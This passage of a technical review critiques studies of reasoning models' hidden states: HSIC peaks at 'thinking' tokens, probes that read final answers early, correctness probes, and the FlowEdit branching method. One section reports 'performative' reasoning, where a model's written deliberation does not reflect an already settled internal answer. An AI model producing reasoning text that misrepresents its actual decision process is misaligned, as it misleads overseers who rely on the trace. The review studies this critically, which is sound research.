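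The estimate was low and stable at most tokens but jumped at a few. Qian and colleagues call a value a peak if it exceeds the third quartile of its trace by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range. Across the six models, the share of tokens that were peaks ranged from 0.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4.8% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

This rule finds outliers in almost any set of numbers. It would mark about 0.35% of values from a normal distribution and 4.8% of values from an exponential distribution, which has a smooth tail and no separate group of peaks. The number of peaks is therefore weak evidence that something distinct happens at these tokens. Their height is better evidence, at least for the Llama model. Its peaks were on average 4.5 interquartile ranges above the median, compared with 3.0 for the marked values of an exponential distribution.

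The traces also averaged only 490 to 512 tokens for every model, which suggests a limit of 512. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so the peaks probably come from only the opening of their reasoning.

### What the estimator measures

Mutual information between such long vectors is hard to estimate, so Qian and colleagues use the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) as a substitute. It measures whether examples with similar hidden states also tend to have similar answer vectors.

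1. For each pair of examples, compute the similarity of their hidden states, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls.
2. Do the same for the answer vectors.
3. Center both tables of similarities, so that every row and column adds up to zero.
4. Multiply the matching entries, add the products, and divide by (n − 1)², where n is the number of examples.

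With unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. But a higher HSIC doesn't always mean more mutual information, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves. Doubling every coordinate of a hidden state leaves the mutual information unchanged, because the doubling is reversible, but it changes the distances between vectors and therefore HSIC. So a peak in HSIC could appear where hidden states only become longer or more spread out. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same estimator with a calibrated bandwidth, which may make it less sensitive to scale, but HSIC still doesn't measure mutual information.

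The published values also don't match the formula. With this kernel, the formula can't give a result above 1, but the reported averages for the three distilled Qwen models are between 3.3 and 4.0. The values must include some scaling that the formula leaves out, although multiplying a whole curve by a constant wouldn't move its peaks.

A more serious problem is that HSIC requires many examples, but Qian and colleagues plot a separate curve for each problem. They don't explain which examples they use to estimate HSIC for one token of one trace. If they treated the coordinates of the two vectors as the examples, the curve would measure whether the vectors have related patterns of coordinates, not how much hidden states reveal about answers across problems.

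The paper lacks a simple control that would help here. Researchers could pair each trace with the answer to a different problem and recompute the curve. If the same peaks appeared, they would have little to do with the correct answer.

### The bounds on error

Qian and colleagues also derive two bounds that link mutual information to the model's error rate. Let y be the correct answer, h_j the hidden state at token j, and p_e the probability of a wrong answer. Define the uncertainty that remains after all the hidden states as

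R = H(y) − Σ_j I(y; h_j | h_1, …, h_{j−1})

The lower bound on the error, a form of Fano's inequality, is

p_e ≥ (R − H_b(p_e)) / ln(|Y| − 1)

where H_b(p_e) is the entropy of whether the answer is right or wrong and |Y| is the number of possible answers. Suppose 1,000 answers are equally likely, so H(y) is 6.91 nats, and the hidden states provide 3.91 nats. Then R is 3 nats, and the model must be wrong at least 34% of the time.

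The upper bound is p_e ≤ R/2, with R in bits. The proof covers an ideal guesser who always picks the most probable answer given the hidden states, and the model itself may do worse. If the hidden states preserve the whole question, they determine the correct answer, so R is zero. If applied to the model, the bound would then imply that it never makes a mistake, which is false for many models.

Neither bound shows that peaks matter. The sum in R counts only what each hidden state adds to the earlier ones, while the HSIC curve measures each position separately. If ten hidden states encode the same clue, all ten could be peaks, but the sum would count the clue once.

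### Which words occur at the peaks

To see which words occur at the peaks, Qian and colleagues passed each peak's hidden state through the model's output layer and recorded the most probable next token. For the distilled models built on general-purpose models, frequent tokens included "So", "Let", "Hmm", "The" and "Okay". For QwQ-32B, they included "To", "the", "we" and "Let". The researchers emphasize reflective words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", which they call thinking tokens, but many of the peak tokens are ordinary words. The researchers don't compare these counts with how often each word appears in the traces overall.

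Some of the words at the peaks, such as "wait" and "since", are also among Qwen3-8B's high-entropy connectives. Qian and colleagues didn't measure token entropy, so this overlap doesn't show that the peaks occur where entropy is high. A word with high average entropy can still be nearly certain at a particular position. Researchers could test this by comparing the entropy at peaks with the entropy at other occurrences of the same words.

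Token entropy limits how much a token can reveal about the answer but not how much a hidden state can, so the two amounts need not match. After writing "so the total is 12", a model may assign a 99.9% probability to a period coming next while its hidden state still represents the number 12.

The choice of layer may explain why certain words recur at HSIC peaks. A model uses its last-layer hidden state only to choose the next token, so positions where it is about to write "So" will have similar last-layer vectors regardless of the problem. If those vectors happen to score high on HSIC, "So" will appear at many peaks.

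### Suppressing the words

Qian and colleagues then set the probability of some thinking tokens to zero throughout generation. Accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 fell significantly, while suppressing the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect.

The comparison isn't fair unless the random tokens are equally common. Most tokens in the vocabulary are rare, and banning a few word fragments hardly affects a model that seldom uses them. Qian and colleagues don't mention matching for frequency. Accuracy also didn't decline steadily, and sometimes rose as they banned more words. They explain that a model unable to write "Wait" may write "But wait" instead.

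The ban applies to every occurrence of a word, whether or not there is a peak, so the experiment shows at most that these words help the model reason. Another of their experiments has the same limitation, because it was also triggered by words rather than measured peaks. Whenever the model wrote a thinking token, they passed the hidden state through one of the layers a second time. This raised the Llama model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by 20% in relative terms, which is at most five of the 30 problems.

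### Training a probe to read the final answer

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's hidden states without changing the model. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports how early probes could predict a model's final answer. The study covered DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS (120 billion).

The models answered 5,280 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the researchers saved the hidden states at every token and layer. They cut the traces at random points and trained a probe for each layer to predict, from the hidden states so far, which option the model would finally choose. In its simplest form, such a probe computes

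a_i = exp(q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(q · h_j)

p = softmax(W Σ_i a_i h_i)

Here h_i is the hidden state at token i, and a_i is the weight the probe gives it. The vector q and the matrix W are learned in training, and p contains the probabilities of the options A to D.

The probe is trained to predict the model's own final choice, whether or not that choice is correct. The usual training loss is lowest when the probe's probabilities match the distribution of final choices. A good probe could therefore estimate this distribution in one pass, while resampling estimates it from many continuations.

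On held-out MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final choice correctly 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe that reads only one hidden state reached 31.9%, not far above chance. The final answer seems readable only at certain tokens, so a probe has to combine hidden states from several tokens.

The probe has little room to work out an answer itself, because it only takes a weighted average and applies one linear map. To rule out that possibility, Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels, which reached 28.2%. But this check can't rule it out, because no probe, however powerful, could learn to predict new answers from random labels.

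### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the model's final choice. One was to cut the trace short and force an answer. The other was to have Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and name the option the model seemed to favor, or reply "N/A" if it couldn't tell.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces (41%), the probe gave its leading option a probability of at least 90% from start to finish. For GPT-OSS the share was 24%. In one example, on the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given option B a probability above 90% since the end of the prompt. The researchers call such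 reasoning performative because it reads like deliberation while the model's internal confidence doesn't change.

On the harder questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three methods instead started near chance and improved gradually. The table compares how fast their accuracy rose over a trace. If two methods end up equally accurate, the value is roughly the gap between their starting accuracies, so 0.417 corresponds to about 42 percentage points.

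| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is much sharper for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS. The probes used on GPQA were trained only on MMLU, and their average accuracy on GPQA was 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS. Weak transfer may therefore explain some of their poor early performance, but forced answers, which require no training, show the same pattern.

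The gap on easy questions is wider because the text reader was instructed not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" rather than guess early. DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a reader who knew the subject could often predict its choice before seeing any reasoning, without evidence of a hidden decision. The forced answers are more convincing because they show that the model itself could already give its eventual answer.

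Much of the text also turned out to be unnecessary. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces once the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, with 50% fewer tokens.

Probes could also predict final answers earlier in larger models. Among distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on MMLU, average probe accuracy rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion. Smaller models may recall fewer answers outright and have to work out more of them.

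### Reconsidering a settled answer

Models sometimes write "wait" even when they are confident, so the word is not a reliable sign that the answer is in doubt. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label steps where the model reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, these made up 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout and 4.5% otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

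In the paper's figures, such steps are about half as common in steadily confident responses as in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. The abstract overstates this difference when it says they occur "almost exclusively" in the latter. A steadily confident DeepSeek-R1 trace of 100 steps would still contain two of them on average.

The researchers also checked whether these steps occur near changes in the probe's confidence. They counted a change of at least 20 percentage points between consecutive steps as a shift and looked for reconsiderations in the next ten steps. On MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift for DeepSeek-R1, and for GPT-OSS the rates were 59% after a shift and 35% otherwise. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS. The results also depended heavily on the window and threshold, so one can't assume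 that a model is changing its answer where it writes "wait".

The text and the probe can sometimes switch answers together, even after the probe has reached high confidence. In a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an option that fits Python 2 syntax. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

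### Reading whether an answer is correct

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer is correct. They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and merged pieces until each contained an answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash marked the answers right or wrong, and the probes read the last-layer hidden state at the end of each piece.

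The probe scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 84% of the time on MATH problems answered by the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, and 67% of the time on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between the probe's confidence and its accuracy averaged less than 0.10, but their table has values from 0.10 to 0.14 in six of the 24 combinations of model and dataset.

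The probes didn't transfer well to other kinds of problems. A probe trained on GSM8K ranked 80% of pairs correctly on MATH but only 56% on KnowLogic, compared with 50% for guessing. On AIME its calibration error was 0.25. The probes seem to rely partly on features of particular problems rather than on a general sign of correctness. Difficulty could be one such feature, since these scores, like the ranking test for EDIS, pool easy and hard problems. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same trace would avoid mixing easy and hard problems.

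Zhang and colleagues also tested the probe before the model had written the answer. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece and peaked at 79%. About 77% of this model's MATH answers were correct, so a rule that always predicted "correct" would do about as well as the probe at its peak. The probe's ability to rank answers doesn't depend on that share, and it improved closer to the answer.

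The probe was still useful for deciding when to stop. On MATH, ending the trace at the first answer the probe scored above 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was about five percentage points less accurate than using the probe with a similar number of tokens.

Hidden states may not be needed to predict correctness this well. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* predicts it from features of an uncertainty curve, such as its slope and how straight it is. Across five models on GSM8K and ProntoQA, the best result was equivalent to ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one in 80.7% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' Llama probe reached 82% on GSM8K, though the models and the answers being judged were different.

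### Predicting the outcome distribution

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a hidden state reveals the other answers a model might reach. They used Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the outcome distribution at every token of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's responses to ten AQuA questions, then trained a linear probe to predict that distribution from the hidden state at the same token.

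They also trained a probe on the hidden states of another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, as it read the same text. Gemma can use what the text reveals but has no access to Llama's hidden states. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the measured distribution was 0.11 for the Llama probe and 0.19 for the Gemma probe, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. The Gemma probe therefore achieved 89% of the Llama probe's improvement over that baseline. Only the remaining difference of 0.08 suggests that Llama's hidden states make something available that Gemma's don't.

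Even that difference may have another cause, because Gemma is the smaller model and may understand the text less well. The held-out tokens also seem to come from the same responses as the training tokens. Bigelow and colleagues found that the outcome distribution barely changes over long stretches, so a probe could do well on a held-out token because it was trained on nearby ones. Testing on new responses would show whether a probe can replace resampling. The study is at most a promising start, because it covers only ten questions and one small model.

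### When wording and answer come apart

The probe results show why a model can have high token entropy even after its answer is settled. Suppose a well-calibrated probe gives one of four options a probability of 90%. The answer entropy is then at most 0.435 nats on average, and the remaining tokens together can't carry more information about the answer than that. By comparison, a single high-entropy token in Qwen3-8B's traces has an entropy above 0.672 nats. When DeepSeek-R1 goes through the options for a third time, it may be uncertain how to phrase each sentence, but little of that uncertainty can be about its final choice. Boppana and colleagues didn't measure token entropy, so we don't know how high it was in these traces.

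The reverse can happen as well. A model may write 200 nearly certain tokens to restate a problem and then choose between two interpretations at even odds. Throughout the restatement, token entropy is close to zero while answer entropy is 0.693 nats. The final answer is part of the text still to come, so the chain rule gives

H(A | c) ≤ expected sum of the token entropies from here to the end

If the entropies of all the remaining tokens add up to very little, the answer must be nearly certain. Fluent, predictable text can therefore delay the point where uncertainty about the answer appears in token entropy, but it can't remove that uncertainty.

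Even when a probe can't decode the answer, the model may always reach the same one and not have worked it out yet, as with forced answers. Boppana and colleagues interpret the gradual improvement on GPQA as genuine reasoning, but they didn't resample the traces, so it is unknown whether the final answers were ever in doubt.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

An accurate probe shows that a hidden state contains information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. The information may be a by-product of processing the question that plays no part in how the model reaches its answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes.

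Zur and colleagues did this on a small scale. They took 500 responses that ended in a chosen answer and 500 that didn't, and subtracted the second group's average hidden state from the first's. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden states during generation should push the model towards the chosen answer.

In one problem, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model wrote "loss", and from then on it nearly always answered with a 3% loss. Adding the vector for the correct answer worked fairly well before that token and almost never after it. At least in this example, the intervention worked mainly while the model's answer was still uncertain.

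The result shows that hidden states of this kind can affect the answer, but not that the model normally relies on such a vector. The researchers chose the vector from the position where it best separated the two groups. That position was near the end of the response, where the answer had probably already appeared. The steering experiment used only four questions.

A more specific test is to disable a component and see what the model can no longer do. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, which carry information between token positions, could stop the model from verifying its answers. They found similar components in a general DeepSeek-R1 model.

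A comparable test for the answers that Boppana and colleagues could read early would remove the information the probe uses and let the model continue. If the final answer changed, the model probably depended on that information. An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret, because the model could work out the answer again from the question, which is still in the prefix.

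## Training a model to keep several branches apart

*FLOWEDIT* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method, FlowEdit, for problems with several defensible answers, where the model should write a separate branch for each. The method trains the model so that its hidden states meet two conditions, both stated in terms of conditional mutual information. Tang, Li and colleagues also measured the trained model's token entropy at the start of each branch and in its answer.

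### A problem with four answers

In one of the training problems, Sarah buys a backpack and a $12 water bottle. The backpack has two price tags, one for $40 and one for $50. The discount on backpacks is either 20% or 30%, depending on whom she believes. She pays 8% sales tax on the total and then uses a $5 store credit. How much does she pay?

Only one of the two tags can be right, and only one of the two discounts can be right. Each combination of a tag and a discount gives a different answer.

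| Price tag | Discount | Backpack after discount | Sarah pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 20% | $32 | $42.52 |
| $40 | 30% | $28 | $38.20 |
| $50 | 20% | $40 | $51.16 |
| $50 | 30% | $35 | $45.76 |

Tang and colleagues call a problem ill-posed if its conditions can't all hold at once but some subsets of them can. They call each consistent subset a hypothesis, and count only those that have a unique answer and would become inconsistent if any other condition were added. The backpack problem has four such hypotheses, so a complete response has four branches.

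Some of their examples don't fit this definition. In another problem, Sarah could invest $200, $250 or $300, and the reference solution has a branch for each amount. These are options she is considering, not conflicting facts, so the problem is missing a condition. In a third, a building code requires a foundation to be at least 15 meters wide, and the reference answer assumes a width of exactly 15 meters. A model has to learn such conventions to match the reference answers.

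Earlier work mostly trained models to detect and reject problems like these. A model trained with FlowEdit instead writes an analysis of the conflict, enclosed by two markers, and then one block per branch. Each block starts and ends with a marker and contains a hypothesis, a separator and the answer under that hypothesis. The model writes an end marker after the last block, so nobody has to tell it how many branches to produce.

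### Two aims for the hidden states

The markers also give the researchers fixed places to read hidden states. Let e_a be the hidden state at the marker that closes the analysis, e_k the one at the separator after hypothesis k, and f_k the one at the marker that closes branch k. Training has two aims:

- sufficiency: raise I(e_k; f_k | e_a), the information that a hypothesis carries about its own answer, given the analysis;
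- separation: lower I(e_i; e_j | w_ij), the information that two hypotheses share, given w_ij, which combines e_a with the average state of the hypotheses before both of them.

The backpack problem shows what sufficiency should achieve. If one of its four branches is chosen at random and the hypothesis determines the answer, the hypothesis carries ln 4, or 1.386 nats, of information about the answer given the analysis. It carries no information if the model writes four hypotheses but works out $42.52 each time.

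However, the model computes f_k after writing the answer, when it can still attend to the hypothesis. So it could raise the mutual information by copying some of the hypothesis's wording into f_k, without using the hypothesis any more than before to work out the answer.

### Why the aims need different bounds

Tang and colleagues can't calculate these quantities exactly, so they use estimates that are supposed to bound them. A quantity can be increased by raising a lower bound on it, because once the bound reaches 1 nat, the true value must be at least 1 nat. But reducing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the quantity falls, since the bound could drop from 0.4 nats to zero while the true value stays at 1 nat. Keeping the branches separate means reducing a quantity, so it requires an upper bound.

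For sufficiency, they use InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced as a way of learning useful features from data. A scoring network receives one hypothesis state and N answer states, only one of which belongs to that hypothesis, and gives each candidate a probability of being the right one. If L is the average surprisal of the right candidate, then

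I ≥ ln N − L

The surprisal can't be negative, so the bound can't exceed ln N. FlowEdit's training settings put two problems on a device at a time. If the candidates come only from those two problems, there are between two and eight of them, so the estimate's maximum is between 0.693 nats (ln 2) and 2.079 nats (ln 8).

The limit is even tighter in practice. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that when the true mutual information is 2 bits, the InfoNCE estimate can be at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 bits with 64. They conclude that InfoNCE isn't a valid estimator of mutual information. It may still be a good training objective, since their more accurate version didn't improve the features that models learned for other tasks.

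The choice of wrong candidates matters more. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) prove in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* that InfoNCE is a lower bound on conditional mutual information when the wrong candidates are drawn from the conditional distribution. For FlowEdit, these would be other answers that could follow the same analysis. But Tang and colleagues take the wrong candidates from all other branches in the batch, including branches of other problems.

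Suppose a batch contains one problem about marbles and one about a warehouse, each with a single branch. The scoring network can match each answer to its analysis by topic and ignore the hypothesis. The conditional mutual information is zero because each analysis leads to only one answer, but the network's estimate can still approach ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The estimate is therefore not a guaranteed lower bound on the conditional mutual information, which sufficiency is meant to raise. Other branches of the same problem make better wrong candidates because they share an analysis, but a problem with a single branch has no others to use.

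For separation, Tang and colleagues use a bound from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*. Without the extra condition, it is

I(X; Y) ≤ E_pairs[ln p(Y | X)] − E_shuffled[ln p(Y | X)]

The first average is over real pairs of X and Y, and the second is over pairs in which X and Y are drawn separately. The mutual information has the average of ln p(Y) in place of the second average. By Jensen's inequality, ln p(Y) is at least as large as the average of ln p(Y | X) over separately drawn X, so the right-hand side is never less than the mutual information.

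For example, let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y equal X 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.368 nats. The average of ln p(Y | X) is −0.325 over real pairs and −1.204 over shuffled ones, so the upper bound is 0.879 nats.

This requires the true conditional distribution, which is unknown for hidden states, so a small network q has to approximate it. With an approximation, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If q ignores X, for example, both averages are equal and the estimate is zero, although the true value is still 0.368. Cheng and colleagues prove that the estimate remains an upper bound if q fits the real pairs at least as well as the shuffled ones, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. To keep q accurate, Tang and colleagues update it three times for every update of the language model.

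They also clip the estimate for each pair of hypotheses to between −1 and 1, because small batches make it noisy. Mutual information can't be negative, so lowering the estimate from 0 to −1 can only exploit errors in q or in the sampling. Clipping also makes any estimate above 1 constant, so the pairs of hypotheses that appear most dependent contribute nothing to training.

### Independent hypotheses can still be identical

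Two hypotheses can share no information and still be the same. Suppose a problem has exactly two valid hypotheses, and compare three ways of writing two branches:

| How the model chooses | Information shared between the hypotheses | Responses that cover both |
|---|---|---|
| Each hypothesis at random, ignoring the other branch | 0 | 50% |
| The first at random, then the one not yet used | 0.693 nats | 100% |
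| Always in the same order | 0 | 100% |

The separation term penalizes only the second way, which never repeats a hypothesis. It doesn't penalize the first or the third, although the first repeats a hypothesis half the time. FlowEdit's protection against repetition must therefore come mainly from ordinary training on the reference solutions, whose branches always have different answers.

Later branches can attend to earlier ones, so some dependence between them is unavoidable. To avoid penalizing the model for this dependence, Tang and colleagues add the average of the earlier hypotheses to w_ij. But for hypotheses i and j, with i before j, that average includes only the hypotheses before i, so it can't account for the direct influence of i on j. In a problem with two branches, nothing comes before the first, so the average is a vector of zeros.

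*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the same dependence as an advantage. It trains a model to write several candidate answers in one response, so that each new candidate can build on the earlier ones and explore a part of the solution space they haven't covered. This ability alone isn't enough, because with a fixed single-number reward, the diversity of the answers stopped growing early in training.

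Another approach is to reward coverage directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) has a model write several candidate answers within one chain of thought. The reward counts how many candidates are correct, and a separate reward discourages duplicates. On the backpack problem, such a reward would favor finding all four prices in any order, without requiring an estimate of mutual information between hidden states. Tang and colleagues don't compare FlowEdit with this kind of training.

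### Proposition 1

Two branches of the backpack problem will both mention backpacks, tags and discounts. The separation term should penalize only what the hypotheses share beyond this content. In Proposition 1, Tang and colleagues argue for conditioning on e_a, the hidden state after the analysis, instead of e_x, the hidden state at the marker that opens the analysis.

Let X be the text of the problem and A the text of the analysis. Define

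I* = I(e_i; e_j | X, A)

Δ = I(e_i; e_j | X) − I*

I* is what the two hypotheses share once the problem and the analysis are known, and Δ is the part of their dependence that the analysis accounts for. The proposition assumes that each hidden state is a nearly complete summary of the text before it, as far as the hypotheses are concerned:

I(X, A; e_i, e_j | e_a) ≤ ε_a

I(X; e_i, e_j | e_x) ≤ ε_x

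Then I(e_i; e_j | e_a) is within ε_a of I*, and I(e_i; e_j | e_x) is within ε_x of I* + Δ. If I* is 0.1 nats, Δ is 0.5 and both errors are at most 0.05, conditioning on e_a gives 0.05 to 0.15 nats, while conditioning on e_x gives 0.55 to 0.65. A penalty based on e_x would therefore also push the model to discard structure correctly identified in the analysis.

The proof applies the chain rule in two orders:

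1. Expand the information that e_i carries about e_j and the text (X, A) together, given e_a. Starting with e_j gives I(e_i; e_j | e_a) + I(e_i; X, A | e_a, e_j). Starting with the text gives I(e_i; X, A | e_a) + I(e_i; e_j | e_a, X, A).
2. The text determines e_a, so the last of these terms is simply I*.
3. Setting the two expansions equal gives I(e_i; e_j | e_a) − I* = I(e_i; X, A | e_a) − I(e_i; X, A | e_a, e_j).
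4. By the chain rule and the first assumption, both terms on the right are between 0 and ε_a, so their difference is between −ε_a and ε_a.
5. The same steps with X and e_x give the other result.

The proof is correct, but Tang and colleagues never measure ε_a or ε_x. Both may be tiny in the strict sense, because different texts seldom produce exactly the same vector, so the vector identifies the text. But the small networks that estimate mutual information can't recover a whole problem from one vector, and the penalty depends on how much information they can extract, which the proposition doesn't cover. The proposition also conditions on e_a alone, while the penalty conditions on the earlier hypotheses as well.

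The argument for e_a also requires Δ to be positive, which the proposition doesn't establish. Tang and colleagues assume it because they built the data so that the analysis spells out a division into branches already implicit in the problem. But if the problem fully determines the analysis, also conditioning on the analysis changes nothing, so Δ is exactly zero. Step 2 of the proof uses this same fact, and the dataset has one analysis per problem.

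If the model could write different analyses of the same problem, Δ could be positive or negative. Suppose there are two possible hypotheses, and the model is equally likely to write either one first. After half of the analyses it then repeats the first hypothesis, and after the other half it switches to the other. Given the analysis, the first hypothesis determines the second, so I* is 0.693 nats. Without the analysis, the second is equally likely to be either one whatever the first was, so their mutual information is zero. Conditioning on e_a would therefore increase the measured dependence, and Δ would be −0.693 nats.

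### The dataset and the headline result

Tang and colleagues used a large language model to create 5,000 problems in pure mathematics, daily life and applications such as construction. For each problem, the model first designed the conflict and set the number of branches, from one to four. It then wrote the text and the analysis, and finally solved each branch separately. A separate program recalculated the arithmetic, and people checked a sample. Problems with one branch are well-posed, though some appear to contain a conflict, so a model can't succeed by always branching.

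The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 90% of the problems. The training loss was the ordinary next-token loss on the reference solutions plus 0.1 times the sum of the sufficiency and separation losses. They trained only the vectors for the new markers and small adapters in the attention layers. Training ran for 2,000 steps of 16 problems each, or about seven passes over the data.

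Their main measure, exact match, credits a response only if its set of answers equals the reference set. A second measure, information recovery, divides the number of correct answers found by the size of the response's set or the reference set, whichever is larger. A response that gives three of the four correct prices for the backpack problem scores 0 on exact match and 0.75 on information recovery, whether or not it also includes one wrong price.

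FlowEdit with Qwen3-4B-Base reached an exact match of 0.47. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the closed models tested, scored 0.28 when it was told in the prompt that the problems were ill-posed and asked for every valid interpretation. GPT-5 scored 0.27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.22 with the same prompt. The lead was smaller on information recovery, at 0.51 against 0.41. The table gives exact match with that prompt for pure mathematics, daily life and applications, in that order.

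| Branches | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B-Base, prompted | Qwen3-4B-Base, FlowEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 / 0.11 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.33 / 0.27 / 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.20 / 0.27 / 0.52 | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.78 / 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.89 / 0.27 / 0.58 | 0.33 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.36 / 0.17 / 0.45 | 0.43 / 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.60 | 0.55 / 0.57 / 0.60 |
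| All | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

On four-branch problems, the trained Qwen3-4B has the same score, to two decimals, as the prompted version of the model in every domain. This seems to conflict with the claim that FlowEdit's gains grow with the number of branches. The trained Qwen2.5-3B scores between 0.13 and 0.18 on four-branch problems, well below GPT-5. Some of the groups of problems are very small. The scores on three-branch problems in pure mathematics are all multiples of one-ninth, so there seem to be only nine such problems, with GPT-5 ahead by two.

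The closed models could score low on one-branch problems even when they found the correct answer. On applications with one branch, Haiku had an exact match of 0.32 but an information recovery of 0.55. The difference of 0.23 must come from responses that gave the correct answer along with at least one other. Such responses earn at most half credit, so they made up at least 46% of the total, and Haiku found the correct answer at least 78% of the time. The prompt said that every problem was ill-posed, although it also asked for a single branch if there was no real contradiction. Training on 4,500 similar problems teaches a model when the reference solution has only one branch, whereas the prompted models had no examples.

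Other scores cast doubt on the evaluation. Tang and colleagues also tried a prompt that didn't mention conflicts and asked for one final answer. A response with one answer can't match a set of four, yet with this prompt Qwen3-4B-Base scored 0.54 to 0.61 on exact match for four-branch problems and only 0.14 to 0.19 for one-branch problems. The model may sometimes have listed several prices as its answer, but a small model is unlikely to find all four answers more than half the time when it finds a single answer less than a fifth of the time.

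Tang and colleagues also picked the saved version of the model with the highest exact match on the 500 held-out problems, then reported its results on those same problems. The maximum of many noisy scores is usually too high, so FlowEdit's lead is probably somewhat inflated. They had no separate test set and no problems from outside their own pipeline.

### How much the mutual-information terms contribute

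Tang and colleagues removed the sufficiency and separation losses in turn from the training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to find out what they add. The table's averages are simple means over the three domains, except in the first and last rows, which give the overall scores from the main results.

| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Pure mathematics | Daily life | Applications | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
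| Ordinary training on the format | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| With separation only | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| With sufficiency only | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| With both, using e_x instead of e_a | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Full FlowEdit, ablation results | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Full FlowEdit, main results | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Ordinary training on the reference solutions raised exact match from 0.04 to about 0.34, and the two mutual-information terms together added only about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from examples showing the format and how the problems should branch. The separation term on its own added nothing, which is unsurprising because it doesn't reward covering different hypotheses.

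The full method's domain scores differ between the main results and the ablation. Its score on applications is 0.44 in the first and 0.38 in the second, a difference as large as the whole contribution of the mutual-information terms. The averages are close, so the overall gain may still be real. But with an exact match near 0.4 on 500 problems, the choice of problems alone gives a standard error of about 0.02, so the smaller gaps between partial versions are weak evidence of real differences.

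This also applies to the comparison that Tang and colleagues present as empirical support for Proposition 1. Replacing e_a with e_x lowered the average from 0.40 to 0.33, slightly below the average without the separation term. They predict this drop, but they didn't measure Δ or the mutual information in either version, so the lower score could have another cause.

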